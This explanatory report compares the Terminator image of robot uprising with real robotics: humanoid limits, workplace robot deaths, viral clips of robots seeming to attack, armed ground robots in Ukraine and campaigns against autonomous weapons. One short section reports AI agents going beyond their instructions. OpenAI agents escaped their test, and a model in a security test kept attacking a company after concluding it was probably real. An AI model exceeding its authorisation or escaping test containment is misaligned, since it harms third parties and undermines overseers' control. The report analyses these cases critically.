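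Learning to handle objects is much harder for robots than learning to dance. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) explains that the floor stays the same when a robot dances on it, but a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each react differently when a hand grips them. Engineers can also train a dancing robot quickly in simulation. Jim Fan, who directs robotics at the chipmaker Nvidia, calls such a robot a "blind gymnast", according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. It performs its routine well but can't adapt when it meets an unexpected kerb or a small child.

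In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 jobs for robots, most of them easy for an eight-year-old, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich. Within three and a half months, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence was doing ten of them, which Holson called "wild". But the company's staff first had to guide the robot through each job many times. To teach it to turn a sock inside out, they used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data. Holson's second list, from January 2026, included hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, the newsletter Understanding AI could find nobody who had announced a solution to any of the new tasks.

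Unfamiliar rooms are another problem. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes where it had not trained them, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole job, such as tidying a living room or making a bed. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives the results, which look very different from the running times:

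| Test | Robots' result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | Human record: 57 min 20 s |
| 100 metres | 8.86 s | Fastest robot a year earlier: over 20 s |
| Ten simple hand tasks | 52% success | 4 to 10 times slower than a person at almost all of them |
| Household jobs in unfamiliar homes | 56% success | 9% without data on human behaviour |

The last two results support Brooks's view that robots are poor at manual work, even though they come from companies that build robots or robot software. But Figure's improvement from 9 to 56 percent came from training on a dataset of human behaviour, which is close to the kind of training that Brooks doubts will produce real dexterity.

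Specialists disagree about how good robot hands are. The Hindustan Times article claims that the best ones match or surpass human dexterity, while *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) says they fall far short. The two claims may partly concern different abilities. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says robot hands can be extremely dexterous but can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can find a single grain of sand by touch.

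Humanoids do better when they repeat one job in a prepared place. A Figure robot at a BMW plant in South Carolina worked behind additional safety barriers and moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. But most humanoids don't have jobs like this. More than 60 percent of those shipped between January and June 2026 were meant for research, entertainment or gathering data, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

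Many demonstrations also depend on a hidden operator. Chris Matthieu, whose company makes cameras for robots, says in The Standard's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) that most humanoids on view are remotely controlled or limited to very specific paths and chores. When 1X launched its "consumer-ready" home robot, NEO, a person off to the side was steering it. Buyers will be able to book a remote operator for harder chores. Viewers may credit the robot with its operator's skills.

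The *Terminator* plot also needs machines that can build more machines. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He has a business reason to be optimistic. Assembly is also only the last step, after people have mined the metal and made the chips and motors. But robots are quickly getting cheaper. The average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, almost as much as the total further fall Brooks thought possible. Some of that drop may be due to a shift to smaller models.

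### Deaths and injuries at work

The first robot-related death in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979, when a robot arm for retrieving parts struck a worker. The arm kept running, and nobody found the body for half an hour. *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in national records of workplace deaths. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit the worker. Most of the robots were fixed in place, and 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often when someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

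Layne found the deaths by searching for words such as "robot" and "driverless", so he may have missed some. The number he found barely rose, from 19 in the first half of the period to 22 in the second, even though robots were becoming more common. His data end before companies began selling humanoids in large numbers, so they can't show how dangerous humanoids will be. Rachman and colleagues report that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and that forecasters expected around 82,000 in 2026.

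The pattern is similar in South Korea, where Segye Ilbo's *‘로봇 직원’ 때문에… 年 2.4명꼴 목숨 잃었다* used labour ministry figures to count 26 deaths from industrial robots between 2014 and 2024. About 60 percent of the fatal accidents happened during repairs, inspections or preparation, and in about 83 percent of those, nobody had stopped the robot first. A Korean safety agency's study puts the rate at about six deaths a year per million robots, compared with four in the United States, three in Japan and Britain, and two in Germany. Because the numbers are small, a few deaths could change the ranking.

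Injuries are much more common. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

In 2023 a robot that moved boxes at a Korean vegetable-sorting centre mistook a man for a box and crushed him in its gripper. In September 2026 staff at a Korean food factory stopped a pallet-loading robot to fix a fault, told the workers to leave and restarted it without noticing that one man was still inside (설, 2026, *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*). He died four days later.

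A robot arm pinned and killed Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old mechanic, at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan in April 2025, and the cause is still in dispute. According to Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, his widow's lawsuit alleges that someone had used a special key to bypass a safety mechanism. The company that supplied the machine Adams was repairing blames Stellantis for failing to follow safe working procedures.

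In most of the Korean repair accidents, nobody had switched the robot off, so it was not resisting shutdown as Skynet does. The robots continued their programmed movements while a person was in the way, or failed to recognize that the obstacle was a person. Locks, fences and better sensors can prevent such deaths, whether or not machines could want power.

### Clips of robots that seem to attack

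In June 2026 people around the world watched a video of a Unitree G1 humanoid in a blue clown wig kicking a small boy in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang, in north-west China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) quotes a commenter who wrote that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing" and that the *Terminator* films were right.

Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, gives a less sinister explanation. The robot was performing a martial arts routine, and the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. Such robots can carry out complicated programmed movements but are poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them. The boy was not seriously hurt. In March, another G1 had injured a child with a swinging arm while dancing at a festival.

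NDTV also describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang and began kicking towards the other performers. The article says the number of people had confused the robot, but gives no evidence. Some accidents will look like assaults when companies program robots to do kung fu near crowds.

A clip from September 2026 shows a humanoid robot kicking the remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test in China. It looks even more like the film plot because the robot appears to resist human control. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports that the robot was supposed to mimic human movements and seemed to have malfunctioned. Nobody has confirmed the cause. Showing that the robot was protecting itself would require evidence that its software identified the remote as the device controlling it and aimed the kick at it.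 A robot that imitates human movements could hit a nearby hand without detecting the remote at all.

### Armed robots in Ukraine

People control Ukraine's armed robots. In an operation in the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and flying drones while the pilot sat miles behind the front line. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the unit, told Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko for *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (2026) that this was the first time in history that robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry. Kottasová and colleagues say his claim is hard to corroborate.

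Most ground robots in the war in Ukraine are vehicles on wheels or tracks and look nothing like the metal skeletons of *The Terminator*. Ukrainian forces first used them mainly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. They now also send robots armed with machine guns, and others that carry explosives and destroy themselves in the attack. Zinkevych's unit, NC13, reports more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*).

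Ukrainian officials claimed that ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports over 25,000 in August alone. If officials counted both in the same way, the monthly rate more than tripled. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the earlier missions saved 22,000 lives, but not every soldier who might have gone would have died. NC13's figure of 6,000 lives saved likewise counts the people its robots replaced.

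The robots still need people to operate and maintain them. In late 2025, Ukrainian officers said that a single remote-controlled robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. He argues that drones can't replace infantry, and Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, also expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory.

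The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) warns that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". It cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, that no system on the Ukrainian battlefield could find, select and attack targets entirely by itself. By that account, none was fully autonomous, but weapons change quickly in this war and the finding may already be out of date.

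Some flying drones use software to steer themselves to the target at the end of the flight, which raises their hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to CSIS. They can do this without a stable radio link, which helps when the enemy is jamming signals. But without that link, an operator who notices a mistake in the last seconds may be unable to call the drone back.

In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots towards Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones stopped them, as Axe (2026) describes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. The machines fought one another on behalf of two human armies, rather than joining forces against people as in the uprising story. The war shows that governments will use armed robots in large numbers when they are short of soldiers. This weakens the hope that people will choose not to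 build dangerous machines more than it weakens the claim that machines have no wish to rule.

### AI agents that went beyond their instructions

In two cases, AI agents came closer than any of these robots to defying the people in charge of them. OpenAI's agents escaped their test, and a model in a security test kept attacking a company after working out that it was probably real. As in the films, the systems did things nobody had authorised. But they had no robots or weapons, and neither case showed an aim to rule anyone.

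The agents did not need to become conscious or hate people. The cases therefore support one part of Russell's argument, that a system can cause trouble simply by pursuing a task it already has. They are weaker evidence that it would then try to stay in control, which a takeover would require.

A model already carrying out an attack in a security test could more easily harm a real company than one booking flights. The cases can't show how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary work. Outsiders also depend heavily on companies to notice and disclose such incidents, so there may be others that aren't publicly known.

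### Language models as robot planners

Robots and AI agents increasingly run on similar software. Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, which combines written instructions with camera images to determine the robot's actions. Some developers add a "world model", which learns from video to predict what will happen next, such as how an object will shift when the robot squeezes it.

Some general-purpose models can control a robot even though they weren't designed to. The Hindustan Times article reports that OpenAI's model Astra, when connected to a robot arm and given video from the robot's point of view, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, expects companies like his to supply skills that last five to ten minutes and general AI companies to supply the long-term planning. Understanding AI doubts that skills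 and planning will separate so neatly, because people often change their plans as they learn from doing a task. Physical Intelligence's latest model can keep track of only about the last 15 minutes of its actions.

The main safety change is that robots become harder to predict. John Black of Brain Corp, which makes software-driven robots for narrow tasks such as cleaning floors, says the new models are "nowhere close to reaching the safety levels required". They don't always respond the same way to the same situation, and even the people who build them can't fully understand their behavior. Brain Corp has a commercial interest in simpler robots, but Black's objection is close to Laumond's demand for proof of how a robot will behave.

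Rachman and colleagues also see reliability as the central need. A robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. In a factory these could be expensive, and in a hospital they could kill someone. If a chatbot had the same error rate, its user would usually have time to notice a wrong answer before acting on it.

Language models also make the roboticists' dispute harder to separate from the one about software. If the model that plans a robot's actions can exceed its instructions, as some agents have, the robot might do so too. Its clumsy hands and short memory would limit what it could achieve, but a heavy machine can hurt people without being dexterous. Many people may soon live or work near such robots. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, says that three years ago he probably would not have expected robots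 in daily life in his lifetime, but that he now expects them within five to ten years.

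## How researchers and robot makers use the film image

Some roboticists refuse to discuss robot uprisings with journalists, and others correct the films in public. Campaigners against autonomous weapons borrow the films' imagery, although the weapons they want to ban would obey their owners. In autumn 2026 the robot maker Figure restaged the ending of *Terminator 2* to advertise its humanoids. Defenders of film references say they draw the public into a technical debate about weapons, and critics say they distort that debate, but neither side has much evidence of how they affect the public.

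### Declining to comment

For Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse*, a reporter tried to interview academics and robotics professionals about the popular idea of a robot takeover. Four big names in the field declined. A fifth person, who did not want to be named, said roboticists feared that talking about it in public could hurt their credibility. They also thought that others had already explained it well enough.

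Researchers may stay quiet because they think the matter is settled and have little to add, or because they fear for their reputations, in which case they may be holding something back. The article can't show which reason was more common, because it relies on one anonymous person's account of colleagues, and the four who declined may just have been busy.

Their absence affected what readers learned, because the roboticists who stayed silent would probably have given a less speculative picture. The people who agreed to speak included Louis Del Monte, a physicist, who suggested that machines smarter than people might try to turn them into cyborgs. Frank Tobe, the editor of a robotics business publication, wanted limits on what future robots could do and worried that governments would choose "Superman" over a "valet". Andra Keay, the head of the industry group Silicon Valley Robotics, did not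 expect a head-on conflict.

In *The rise of the machines* (Harrison, 2015), Denny Oetomo, a robotics engineer at the University of Melbourne, says people at parties often ask him when the robots are taking over. He and his colleague Ben Rubinstein, an AI researcher, think machines might one day match people at every intellectual task, but not soon, a view Oetomo calls "the boring answer".

### Correcting the films

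Other researchers are happy to talk about the films. CBS News' *When Hollywood does AI, it's fun but farfetched*, which first appeared on the technology site CNET, asked people who work on AI for the best and worst portrayals:

| Film | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Best | Elegant account of how relations with machines could go wrong |
| *Ex Machina* | Most controversial | Its AIs are indifferent to human values, but a lone genius builds them |
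| *Robot & Frank* | Most underrated | Its robot has to deal with conflicting goals |
| *The Matrix* | Least favourite | Gives machines human characteristics |
| *The Terminator* | Least realistic | Too much about robots, and its AI hungers for power |

The researchers considered no film fully realistic. Some blamed *2001*, their favourite, for spreading the myth that machines come to crave power. Appel and colleagues used *Robot & Frank* in their experiment with students.

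CBS News reported that the AI community "universally" reviles *The Terminator*, but didn't say how many people it had asked. The people it quoted disliked the film for different reasons. Oren Etzioni, who had argued that experts don't see superintelligent AI as a threat, complained that it "feeds the stereotype of evil robots". Meia Chita-Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, thought the Terminator appealed to the subconscious more than technical reports did, but that the truth about what might go wrong was more nuanced. A researcher's dislike of the film therefore doesn't show whether they expect a takeover.

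This makes public corrections easy to misread. People who hear that machines won't spontaneously turn evil may conclude that machines are safe, but some of the researchers worried about a machine that carries out its mission to a logical extreme. The article imagines one that has to cure cancer, has access to nuclear codes and eliminates the disease by wiping out humanity, which is the paperclip argument with a more sympathetic task.

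Oetomo instead said there were "more realistic problems" than robots taking up arms, such as a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or stop so suddenly that it kills its passenger. Engineers can work on that problem now, but his example doesn't show that the more distant danger of a robot uprising is unreal.

### Killer robots that obey orders

In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who later surveyed roboticists about automation, announced an open letter against autonomous weapons. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories. By January 2016, 3,037 had signed, along with more than 17,000 other supporters, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The signatories included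 past and present heads of robotics associations and working roboticists such as Allison Okamura of Stanford.

The letter hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2015) does not count cruise missiles, or drones for which people make all the targeting decisions, as autonomous weapons. The signatories thought autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, would need no rare materials, so every major military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and terrorists and dictators would eventually get them. They acknowledged the arguments that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties and that it would make going to war easier. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

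This argument depends on only one of the assumptions behind the *Terminator* plot, the one about weapons. The danger comes from an owner whose machine works as intended. Someone who considered the uprising absurd could sign without contradiction.

The signatories also wanted to protect their own field. They feared that AI weapons would cause "a major public backlash against AI" and deprive society of AI's benefits. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

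The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that welcomed the letter, used more dramatic language. Campaigners say "killer robots" to attract attention to a complex issue, according to Good Authority. They have also drawn on the history of real weapons. A week after the letter, Peter Asaro did both in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Scientific American article that recalled the 70th anniversary of the atomic bomb.

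Russell and the Future of Life Institute then made their own horror film, the short *Slaughterbots* (2017). In it, a company boss presents palm-sized drones in the style of a phone launch. Each drone recognises a face and kills its target with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers later use the drones against politicians and students. *Terminator 2: 3-D* also began with a weapons company's product demonstration, but its robots went out of control, whereas the drones in *Slaughterbots* are dangerous because they work perfectly.

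In The Conversation in October 2022, Walsh contrasted Hollywood's killer robots with the ones he expected. He wrote that real killer robots would be much simpler machines, only a little more sophisticated than those in a hobby shop. He put sentient humanoids with evil intent many decades or even centuries away. He thought films about armed drones, such as *Eye in the Sky* (2015), came closest to the truth. His timescale fits sentience better than the human shape, since the company Foundation now makes humanoids for military customers. But the armed robots in use in Ukraine are mostly drones and small vehicles, as he expected.

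Walsh still used the films he had criticised. He opened with a forthcoming courtroom drama about a murderous sex robot and ended by urging Australians who wanted to avoid "this Hollywood future" to contact their politicians.

### The robot makers' pledge

Walsh was responding partly to a pledge by six robotics companies not to arm their general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics announced on 6 October 2022 that it had joined Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree in making the pledge (Fortune, 2022). Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) says the companies had discussed the problem over the previous year.

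Robotics and Automation News (2022) published the full text of the companies' pledge. They promised not to weaponise their mobile robots or the software that controls them, or to support others who did. They would review customers' plans "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law.

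The companies, like the researchers in 2015, worried about their reputation as well as people getting hurt. They wrote that armed robots would damage public trust and that a few people's makeshift attempts to arm commercial robots had already increased public concern.

Walsh called the pledge "more virtue signalling than anything else". Other people had already mounted guns on copies of Spot, and a company can't easily control what happens to a robot after selling it. Within two months of the pledge, a Chinese company had shown a robot dog that carried a machine gun and could be dropped into place by a drone, according to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022).

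Walsh wanted governments to regulate the weapons, as they do chemical weapons. He conceded that some people would break the rules, but thought the rules would at least stop arms companies from selling the weapons openly. The robot makers also wrote that their pledge was not enough, and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse. The pledge could still help if it led a company to refuse a customer or design a robot that is harder to arm. Its success is hard to check because it sets no standard for reviewing customers and no deadline for adding safeguards.

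### Figure's molten-steel video

The robot maker Figure also embraced the film image. On 19 August 2026 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, asked on the social network X for ideas for a "proper sendoff" for the company's old F.02 humanoids, which were filling up its headquarters. Arnold Schwarzenegger replied, "You should melt them", which NDTV Profit used as the title of its article. By early October Figure had released a video in which its robots leapt into molten steel while Schwarzenegger watched in protective clothing.

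Figure gave practical reasons for destroying the robots. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI robot company decommissioned its robots ‘Terminator-style’ in a 75-ton vat*, the robots contained proprietary technology, and taking them apart would have kept engineers from working on a newer model. Foundries in the United States and Mexico refused to accept robots with lithium batteries, but Figure eventually found a foundry in Imatra, Finland, that would take them.

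Figure trained an AI model on the movements of stunt performers, and the robots practised by jumping from the second floor of the company's offices onto an airbag. Wilkins (2026), in *Horde of Obsolete Humanoid Robots Made to Hurl Themselves Into Vat*, quotes Figure's account of the filming. The team had 24 hours and six melts, with about 20 minutes in each before the steel formed a crust.

At the end of *Terminator 2*, Schwarzenegger's robot asks to be lowered into molten steel so that nobody can use its technology to build Skynet. The robot maker Figure copied the scene closely. One robot took hold of a chain and descended into the vat, and one gave the film's thumbs-up as it sank. But Figure's purpose was almost the opposite, since it destroyed the robots to keep their technology from competitors while it built more advanced ones. It made souvenirs from the melted metal, and the $1,900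 robot heads sold out, according to 凤凰网's *Figure机器人自跳熔炉！复刻《终结者》名场面，施瓦辛格亲自站台* (2026).

The melting was real, as the American television station KGTV told viewers who suspected a fake. It is less clear how much the robots did by themselves. iDNES.cz's *Roboti spáchali sebevraždu skokem do roztaveného kovu. Dostali to příkazem* points out that the claim that the robots jumped autonomously comes mainly from Figure and that no independent audit is publicly available. Wilkins suspects the robot on the chain had plenty of human help.

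The Czech headline says that the robots committed suicide on command, and Libertad Digital's *Adiestran a robots con IA para que se suiciden en un horno* (2026) also calls it suicide. The word "suicide" implies that the robots understood that the furnace would destroy them and chose to jump. Figure describes only a model that learned to aim a jump, so the stunt is not evidence that capable machines would accept shutdown.

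Imperatrice (2026) notes in *Avec Arnold Schwarzenegger, Figure fait fondre ses robots humanoïdes comme dans Terminator* that the tribute did not amuse everyone and that part of the public finds humanoid robots frightening. A Russian report, *Hasta la vista, robot. Шварценеггер отправил гуманоидных роботов в расплавленную сталь* (2026), describes social media users joking that the clip would hardly help humanity's case if the machines ever rose up. These comments come only from people who chose to post, so they can't show how most viewers reacted or whether the video made anyone more afraid. Figure evidently expected its customers to treat the uprising as a joke, whereas the companies behind the 2022 pledge worried that frightening images would harm public trust.

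### Does the Terminator help the debate about weapons?

Critics of the campaign against autonomous weapons say it uses frightening imagery in place of argument. Carpenter reports that the roboticist Ronald Arkin, a proponent of such weapons, accused the coalition of relying on "pathos" and "hype". Keith Wagstaff of NBC News asked whether "hysteria over the robopocalypse" could hold back technology that might save lives. If autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers, a ban that people supported because of a film could lead to more deaths. Determining whether they do requires evidence of how the weapons perform, which neither the films nor complaints about them provide.

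Film images can also confuse people about what a ban on autonomous weapons would cover. Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, note that the term "autonomous weapons" can refer to drones, ships, robot soldiers or even computer viruses, and that people fill the gaps in its meaning with imagination, including science fiction. They regard fully autonomous weapons beyond human control as largely a possibility, not a military reality. Someone who pictures a T-800 may think the problem is decades away and overlook drones that already steer themselves through the last seconds of an attack.

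People other than campaigners also use these images. Carpenter describes Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opening a talk on the weapons with a picture from *Terminator 2*. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she argues that journalists and independent bloggers, not the campaign groups, do most of the science fiction framing. But the groups have done some of it themselves. Her later article *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016) cites a piece from the campaign's own website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

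Carpenter also doubts, in *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), that films created the concern. She argues that American films and series show lethal robots in many different ways, so Hollywood alone can't explain why the uprising became the dominant image. She suspects that people were already uneasy about letting machines decide to kill. Her later experiment with Kevin Young fits this view, since neither film reminders nor the label "killer robots" had an overall effect.

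The best-known argument for using the Terminator to discuss killer robots is *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* (2017), by Christopher Menadue, a literature researcher at James Cook University in Australia. In August 2017, Walsh and more than 100 founders of robotics and AI companies called on the United Nations to regulate killer robots, in the same week that *Terminator 2* returned to cinemas in 3-D. Menadue welcomed the coincidence. He wrote that research had shown the Terminator to be a good way to engage people in policy on these weapons, and that fiction seemed to keep the discussion on real issues.

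The research he linked to was Carpenter's 2016 article, which draws on interviews with leading campaigners and observation at campaign events. Those methods can show how people already in the debate use science fiction, but not whether a picture of a Terminator brings in members of the public who would otherwise have ignored the subject. Menadue's own survey found that science fiction consumers included all age groups and were 54 percent female, so such references could reach a broad audience, though this doesn't show that they persuade people to take part.

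The experiment by Young and Carpenter doesn't settle this either. They asked everyone in the sample about autonomous weapons, whereas campaigners say "killer robots" to get people to notice the subject in the first place. A name could double an article's readership without changing anyone's opinion. Researchers could test this by sending out the same article under different headlines and pictures, then comparing how many people opened it and what they remembered about the weapons.

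Critics who say that the robot apocalypse distracts from present harms have even less direct evidence. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among people who encountered warnings about existential risk. Money raised by fear of advanced AI has also funded work on a present problem. Harrison reports that Rubinstein was one of 37 researchers who shared $7 million from Elon Musk through the Future of Life Institute. Rubinstein used his grant to study how attackers could manipulate existing machine-learning systems, though one grant programme can't show what funders would otherwise have supported.

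Slow diplomacy is poor evidence for either side. In June 2026, almost eleven years after the open letter, governments were still meeting in Geneva to discuss how to respond to military AI. The countries that discussed autonomous weapons in 2015 made decisions by consensus, which allows a single government that wants the weapons to block a ban, however the public pictures robots. That rule could explain a delay that critics could blame on the campaign's imagery.
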